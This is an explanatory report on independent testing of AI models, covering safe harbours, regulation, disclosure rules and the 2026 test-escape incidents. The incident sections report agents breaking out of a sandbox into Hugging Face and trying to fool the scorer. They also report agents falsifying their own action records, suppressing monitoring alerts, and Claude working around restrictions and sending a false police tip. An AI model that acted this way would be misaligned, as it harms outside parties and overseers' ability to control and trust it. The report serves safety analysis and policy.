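Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts for testing. A company that has promised not to sue can still have an automatic filter close a researcher's account overnight, with almost no effort and no judge involved. Longpre and colleagues report that suspensions without refunds can quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars, and that some companies also block their credit cards and email addresses. A researcher whose account stays open could still be sued after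 she publishes. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no account to lose, which partly explains why so much independent testing has used Meta's Llama models.

For their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection told users why they had been penalised, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Anthropic, Meta and Cohere apparently offered neither.

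Several of the companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account. They did not cover jailbreaks or attempts to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrassed either company had little assurance of protection. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear.

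The review covers policies from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and companies have changed some of them since. Stanford HAI's 2025 finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection relied on the same review. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. They then mostly offered rewards for finding security flaws, with much less for safety research.

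Small differences in wording can matter. The US Justice Department defines good-faith security research partly as work designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. In its safe harbour, IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". IBM probably means damage to its computers, but a researcher might worry that bad publicity also counts as harm.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a follow-up paper by 34 authors, which offers legal wording that developers can adopt and a checklist for testers who want to show good faith. Evaluators can also put some pressure on developers. For example, Transluce may decline to give advance notice of a flaw to a company that has no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

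A company's promise cannot protect a tester from criminal prosecution. That protection requires a government decision and sometimes a new law, such as the defence Britain has planned for authorised testers of abuse-image safeguards.

### Would attackers claim good faith?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour protects people based on what they do, so criminals could not gain protection by calling themselves researchers, as developers might fear. If a dispute reached court, the tester would have to show that she had followed the rules. Someone who used a model to write ransomware and never reported a flaw could not show this, and anything already illegal would remain illegal. A company that promised not to sue good-faith researchers would therefore give up very little, because it could still sue criminals.

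This reply is much weaker for account bans, because a judge can examine a tester's conduct a year later, while a model answers within seconds. If a company switched off enforcement for anyone who mentioned research, an attacker could get the instructions he wanted before anybody checked his claim. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour, and suggest two ways to handle it.

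One option is the scheme already described, in which universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it, and would be responsible for the people it had approved. This could work well for a laboratory that plans to send 50,000 hostile prompts, but it would be less useful to an artist who happens to notice something odd. A developer could also weaken the scheme by accepting only a few friendly partners.

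Developers could also keep the ordinary filters and give suspended users a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer. An attacker who lied would gain nothing until a person had read the explanation. A genuine researcher would lose a few days, which would probably be tolerable if she could count on a fair answer. Developers could offer appeals to everyone and approve large projects in advance, without having to believe whatever a user types in either case.

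### HackerOne's framework and the companies' own programmes

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its clients can adopt. Clients that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass the client's technical protections. Clients also grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and, if someone else sues a researcher, will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The research must concern a system the client owns or controls, and the researcher must report it while the programme is active.

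Under the framework, good-faith AI research includes looking for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, so it could cover problems other than security, such as the hospital chatbot's weak Somali. Researchers may lose their protection if they demand payment before handing over findings, damage systems unnecessarily, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a competing product.

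HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice, and the company should not withdraw protection retrospectively. This addresses the "sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues criticised, although the guidance names no independent body to settle disputes. The safe harbour contains no specific promise to keep or restore accounts. An exemption from the terms of service removes the reason for a ban, but an automatic filter may not take the exemption into account.

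HackerOne's clients have to opt in to its AI safe harbour, whereas new programmes get its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default. Adopting the AI version doesn't add to the systems that people may test, so a hospital could display the AI safe harbour badge on its programme while leaving its chatbot out of scope.

HackerOne does not appear to have published a list of companies that have adopted the framework, so it is unclear how many have. It names Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, but a customer need not have adopted the AI safe harbour. It also gives examples of organisations with safe harbours, such as the UK Ministry of Defence and John Deere, but these illustrate safe harbours in general rather than adoption of the AI framework. Researchers can check individual programmes for the badge. So far, the framework shows that lawyers can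 write a broad promise fairly briefly, but it does not show that developers are willing to make one.

Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the largest developers have kept more control over outside testing. OpenAI decides which members of its Red Teaming Network get which work, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic also tells them not to reveal a vulnerability until it has given them notice, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

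In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws. People can report ways to hijack an agent, leaks of the company's own information, and methods of evading account bans. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms, which researchers must apply to join. A hijack by a third party's text qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This saves OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes an attack that works once in a hundred attempts, which a criminal could repeat until it succeeded.

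OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the programme's categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. The advice about crushed tablets might qualify if a clear warning would fix the problem. A gradual drift in a chatbot's advice over eleven weeks would be harder to submit, because people might not know what to fix.

### American policy

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers work done solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who makes the hospital's chatbot reveal a patient's appointment fits this description. The policy may not cover a researcher who gets past the chatbot's filters to check for racist medical advice, because such advice is not obviously a security flaw.

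HackerOne has asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the policy gave security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had issued no further guidance by January 2026. Even a broader policy would guide federal prosecutors but would not prevent a company from suing.

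US states have concentrated on what developers must do. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The analysis covers researchers who use an AI model to test other systems, not those who test the model itself. None of the bills makes these researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

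Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, thinks the laws could still make their work harder, because a developer that must plan for catastrophic cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. For example, the hospital's specialist may have a signed contract when she asks a model to help her analyse a scan of the hospital's network, but the model has no access to the contract and the developer has little reason to check for one. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and notes that developers already refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

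The bills' thresholds make a direct effect unlikely. In California and states with similar wording, the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no hospital test comes near that. But a filter has to allow or block a request before anyone knows what damage would result, so a developer may block an entire type of request because a rare one could lead to disaster.

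Connecticut's law has the most useful wording for testers. It counts access as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorised or exceeds the permission given, so a test within the limits of the owner's consent isn't an attack. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the tester's request as misuse. Preventing that would require a safe harbour.

In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework for measuring whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The tests are meant to take place before release, and companies choose whether to take part. The government therefore tests with the developer's permission, much as it would under a contract. This arrangement does not protect an independent researcher who tests the same model after its release.

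### European law

The European Union has a voluntary code for developers and compulsory powers for its own regulator. Besides the undefined "appropriate" access mentioned earlier, the Code of Practice asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the evaluators they admit after a model's release, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. This combines the two protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but covers only evaluators the developer has accepted.

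Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, either to check whether the developer is complying with the law or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the access the Commission may demand. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission may ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

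Developers must provide access by a deadline the Commission sets, without technical restrictions that would seriously hinder the work. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs of what evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret without a secure enclave, but removes one of the main ways to detect a tester who misuses access or someone using a tester's stolen password. The regulation makes the outside experts the Commission appoints partly responsible for guarding against such misuse, by requiring them to protect confidential information and maintain suitable security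 throughout their appointment.

The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about their independence. A developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

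Some of these safeguards appeared only in the final version. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, submitted in April, Uuk (2026) criticised the draft for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest, and asked for a way to remove those who lost their independence. The final regulation has both. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, also wanted a 12-month ban on experts taking jobs with developers afterwards. The regulation has no such ban, so a job offer like the one in Bak-Coleman's story could tempt the Commission's experts too.

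Under the regulation, outside lawyers and experts who see confidential files on a developer's behalf must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The people who test the model have no such duty, though it would be simple to add one.

Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that matched a model's complexity and for explicit access to versions without safeguards. The regulation leaves the length of the evaluation period to each decision and doesn't explicitly mention such versions. The Commission could probably still demand them, since developers must provide every element of the model needed for the evaluation. These powers could give European evaluators deeper access than any developer has offered, but only for tests the Commission chooses to run. They give no new rights to a university researcher or a hospital's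 volunteers.

### Attacking a bank while it is open

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Authorities select the firms. For each test, specialists first study who might realistically attack the firm and how, and the testers then imitate those attackers.

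The test runs on the live systems behind the firm's important services, because a copy might not have the same weaknesses. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it, but the staff who defend the systems do not know about it. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards the testers and defenders review what happened, and the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs.

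This kind of test combines features that AI developers often treat as alternatives. The authority approves the limits of the test, but the testers can change their route as they learn more. They must be qualified, and insured against their own mistakes. The firm cannot ignore the report, because the authority knows what needs repair. A similar test of the hospital's chatbot would cover the model's answers and the staff who receive the chatbot's error reports. But it would be a poor way to discover that the chatbot's Somali is weak, because real attackers have no reason to look for that.

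Even here, a bank cannot on its own authorise an attack on its cloud supplier. If the supplier's systems fall within the test, the bank must arrange for the supplier to take part, and contracts for important services must require suppliers to cooperate. The hospital could ask for the same clause when it renews its contracts for the model and the booking software.

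## What happens when a test goes beyond its limits

Rules of engagement bind the people who sign them, but an AI agent can still reach systems outside the agreed scope of a test. In July 2026, agents in a closed security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and several of Anthropic's tests affected outsiders the same year. Both companies have since introduced safeguards that should make tests easier to contain and stop. However, sealing a test off completely means that testers learn less about how agents behave among real websites and people.

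### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was meant to be tightly bounded. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to break into one piece of software through one stated weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a hidden piece of data. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the other agents. It could install software, but only through a service inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company left out some of the safeguards used in its products to measure what the models could do.

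OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in the software service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with the safety group Redwood Research. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. By 13 July, agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

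The agents had in effect replaced the test's targets and permitted methods, although nobody at OpenAI had changed either. This made the test open-ended, though it was still closed to outside testers.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Agents first used the software service as a message board on 12 May, during training, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both around that time, but the leaders who dealt with a later security incident did not realise how important the messages were.

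On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

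Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

### Cheating on a test that could not be passed

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that marks the tasks, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had both motives, but the scorer was the main one for about 60%. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

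OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the motive that METR found most often. But METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

Both accounts agree that impossible tasks contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

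Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few declined to take part, but METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six in which one considered it.

METR's investigation was itself narrowly limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI answering seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had chosen. They could not query the research model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it left out nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had taken enough care,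 because the investigation did not cover the company's safeguards.

### A false tip to the police

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found the four intrusions described earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the testing partner as Irregular and reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to get past a barrier to reach it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

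On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

One of these cases began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model posed as someone who knew about a killing and submitted a tip. The site marked it as spam, so it never reached detectives.

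CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The model sent the tip through a form that anyone could fill in, so it did not have to break into anything. The risk came from the assignment, because an agent that may do whatever seems natural on random pages will sooner or later find a form that goes to a real person. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

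### People who never agreed to a test

Neither Hugging Face nor the people whose passwords the agents found online had agreed to OpenAI's test. The agents also took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch attacks. Modal's Akshat Bubna told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. This explains how the agents got in, but leaving a sandbox open does not give others permission to use it.

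OpenAI acknowledges that the agents also obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, an outside company, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. An ordinary tester who came across such material would have to stop and report it, but the agents shared what they found with each other.

It is not obvious who the tester was. OpenAI's researchers started the test, and the agents were the systems they were testing, but to Hugging Face the agents were intruders that OpenAI had let loose. One agent even accepted permission from another. It had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems until the other posted "GO" on the message board, though no agent had the right to authorise this. In Anthropic's intrusions, responsibility is further divided between the company that supplied the model and the partner that built the test.

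The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. These developers would also have to report certain serious incidents, including loss of control, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Read literally, that exemption could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a structured test at the time. The draft dates from before the break-in became public. A better exemption would cover only incidents that stay within systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

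### Testing the test environment

OpenAI had checked its sandbox before the incident, but the agents combined previously unknown weaknesses in the software service. OpenAI now plans to put risky work behind two independent layers of network controls, and to red-team the test environment as well as the model by having its own models attack the barriers regularly. A barrier that withstands these attacks may still fail against a more capable model, so the company also wants several controls that do not depend on each other.

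A much simpler check, trying to open an outside web page from inside the test before it began, might have prevented Anthropic's intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. The company did find setup mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Testers therefore need to check for setup mistakes as well as sandbox escapes.

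### When to stop, and whom to tell

OpenAI also now tells staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes, so it could take an hour to pause the activity. That would have been fast enough in July, when agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several. A faster attack might be over before anyone had read the alert.

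Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It will probably end some harmless tasks too, which is reasonable when a test could affect people outside it.

Monitoring works only if agents cannot interfere with it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These cases were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. In October, however, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The monitor and its records should therefore be kept on a system that the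 agents cannot reach.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken or impossible task instead of trying ever riskier methods. Test designers can help by removing tasks that have no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

When containment fails, the people affected need to know quickly so that they can change passwords and look for damage. They may not find out by themselves. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models reached had not noticed the intrusion, according to Axios. But notification deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident, so they do little good if the company rarely checks its records. After any test that might have reached outsiders, somebody should review the logs within days. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that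 companies systematically record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes it a public nuisance under state law. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The state called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

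OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the safeguards and reports it had produced since July. As of 17 November, the court had not ruled on the claims.

When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, it had evidence that agents in the same kind of test had taken control of the software service and used it to communicate. It could have foreseen another escape without knowing which company the agents would attack. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the exact route to Hugging Face was hard to predict. The earlier evidence still supports the state's claim of foreseeability, though a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance.

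Making developers pay for such incidents would give them a reason to spend more on containment, but it could also make them less open. Bonta's complaint cites problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, and METR worried while writing its report that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. Courts or lawmakers could reduce that risk by treating companies more leniently if they report incidents promptly.

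### What a sealed test misses

If OpenAI's barriers had held, ExploitGym would have produced a score, but the company might not have learned how readily hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat. This is a serious argument against cutting agents off altogether. It supports studying agents in groups, but it doesn't justify exposing strangers to them. Researchers could instead give a group of agents a shared message board and some invented companies to attack, all on isolated machines.

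Imitating the rest of the internet is harder. Real websites change without warning, require logins and contain misleading instructions, and the people who run them may reply. A designer of practice websites would probably think of a shop and a booking page long before a murder tip line. Artificial websites may also make a test easier for a model to recognise.

Removing internet access can even encourage an agent to try to escape. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files that the agent could not open without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get online through the software service. Testers who disconnect an agent therefore have to supply the files it needs or drop the task.

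Testers can also let agents read the web without letting them act on it. OpenAI plans to limit some of its riskier work to a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. An agent that had only a copy of the Philadelphia site could have filled in the form, but nobody would have received the tip. Stored pages cannot show how a website or its staff would respond, so testers who want to study that need a working replica or the owner's permission. The hospital could use a test copy of its booking system and ask nurses to answer the chatbot's messages as they normally would.

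Like the hospital's unfiltered chatbot, a model tested without its usual safeguards does not represent the finished product, even on a realistic replica. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

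## How much of what testers find should be published

A successful test leaves a record of attacks that worked. The developer needs this record to repair the system, but a criminal could use it to attack the system before the repair is finished. Testers can usually reduce the danger by publishing what they tested and how often the system failed, while keeping the working attacks private. Developers and governments often control what is published and when, and not always for safety reasons.

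### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the party that can fix a flaw and publish after an agreed time. The private warning protects users, and the deadline gives the owner a reason not to ignore the problem. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company does this when Claude finds flaws in other people's software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the process is roughly this:

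1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. Anthropic reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, with a suggested repair if it has one.
2. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator, and the deadline keeps running.
3. The maintainers have 30 days to fix a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days to fix any other. They may get 14 more days if they are making progress. If criminals are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.
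4. Anthropic announces the flaw when a patch comes out or the time runs out, whichever happens first.
5. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install it.

Until 2027 the deadline is 90 days. A shorter one makes sense if attackers with similar models would soon find the same flaws, but maintainers are already struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, about one in eight. While Anthropic was checking and reporting the first flaw in the Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk.

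Finders can miss deadlines too. VulnCheck, a security company, complained in June 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings were still secret after the 90-day limit. Anthropic may have withheld them to protect users of unpatched software, but outsiders could not tell.

### Why flaws in AI models fit badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has one owner, who can fix it so thoroughly that the details become harmless. Flaws in AI models often have no single owner or no complete fix. Suppose a volunteer discovers that the hospital's chatbot will explain how to take an overdose if she asks for it as dialogue in a play. The developer can train the model to refuse that request, but asking for a song or a letter might still work. If the volunteer publishes after 30 days, she may give attackers a method that still works if they change the format.

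The same trick may also work on models from four other companies. If the tester publishes as soon as the fastest company has dealt with it, she exposes the users of the other four. If she waits until all five have dealt with it, the slowest company controls the publication date.

When Claude finds a flaw shared by many software projects, Anthropic aims to warn all of them before publishing. Anthropic asks outsiders who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company themselves. Its policy for outsiders, last updated in February 2025, covers security flaws in its websites and applications, but not red teaming of models or problems with what the models write. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but the policy sets no timetable for fixing or publishing them.

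Some faults have no obvious owner. The hospital chatbot's weak Somali could be due to the developer's training data, the hospital's instruction to keep answers short, or both. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and the hospital and its Somali patients might disagree about whether a vague answer counts. There is little reason to keep this fault secret, because knowing about it would not help an attacker much and would help patients decide when to telephone a nurse instead. Testers can publish findings like this without waiting for a repair.

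### HAWK and the case for publishing

Publication lets other people check a result. It also makes outside testing more independent, because a developer cannot hide a finding once it is public. Two discoveries in cryptography in 2026 show when these benefits outweigh the danger of helping attackers.

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers, that NIST was considering as a future US standard. Nobody was using it yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack in about 60 hours of work. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

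Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with demonstration code and a notice to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. No user needed time to install a patch, so publishing the details carried little risk.

The code also made the result easy to verify. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can run an attack like this and see whether it recovers the key. On the same day, Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody could run that attack in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If Anthropic had kept both attacks secret, outsiders would have had to trust its judgement equally on each, even though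 it had much stronger evidence for the first.

### The findings of December 2026

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography already in use. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

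The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't patch them and have to move to newer, "post-quantum" methods that use different mathematics. The two companies had planned to take several years over this, but now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. People can switch without knowing how the attack works, which is a good argument for publishing the warning and withholding the method.

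Secrecy still caused problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and that officials had asked for a pause in the research. When warnings came out, they conflicted with each other and rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The public also could not check the discovery. The best available substitute was the opinion of the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). That second opinion came from a close ally of the US government, after a briefing from the National Security Agency (NSA).

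The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, to defend continuing their research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if people need time to assess the danger and respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research, because no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. As the article discloses, she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more work on cryptography.

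Her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and a third could do the same without telling anyone. Withholding the method therefore gives people time, which is useful only if they spend it changing their systems. She also credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review, and the restricted findings have had little of either in public.

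Anthropic handled another discovery in a way that allowed more independent checking. In November it privately showed several cryptographers a possible attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. It published the work on 30 November, and a new group of independent experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment that found no practical break of any standard in use. Rumours had already spread by then, partly because the group's website had promised a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thinks commentators should have waited. Waiting might be easier if such a group already existed and regularly published unremarkable findings.

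Independent experts could also examine restricted findings in confidence and publish only their conclusion. Readers would still have to trust these experts, but would not have to rely solely on the companies that made the discovery and the governments they had told.

### Rules for evaluators

International guidance so far covers ordinary tests better than red teaming. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued its first practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs, record which safeguards were on, and document any jailbreaks they tried. But the document does not cover red teaming or the interpretation of results, and recording a jailbreak does not settle who may read the record. Earlier that year, UK AISI's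 *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what to share and what to withhold among the questions on which members had not agreed.

In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one member, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, has since recommended publishing as much as possible, with three exceptions. Evaluators may withhold datasets with dangerous contents, details of attacks that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, they can explain how they built and checked it, and could add harmless invented examples. To reduce this contamination of training data substantially, they would have to keep a large share of the test questions private, though the institute doesn't specify exactly how much.

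The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more under suitable controls, and the developer may get every detail it needs to fix the problem. For the overdose trick, the hospital's volunteer could publish that a fictional setting got past the filters in 12 of 50 attempts, and send the exact wording only to the developer and a government institute. Other researchers would know to test fictional settings, but they could not repeat her test exactly.

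| Rules | What they cover | When findings become public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for flaws Claude finds | Other people's software | After a patch, or after 30 or 45 days | Full details, usually for 30 days after a patch |
| Anthropic, for reports from outsiders | Its own websites and applications | Once Anthropic gives written notice | Everything until then |
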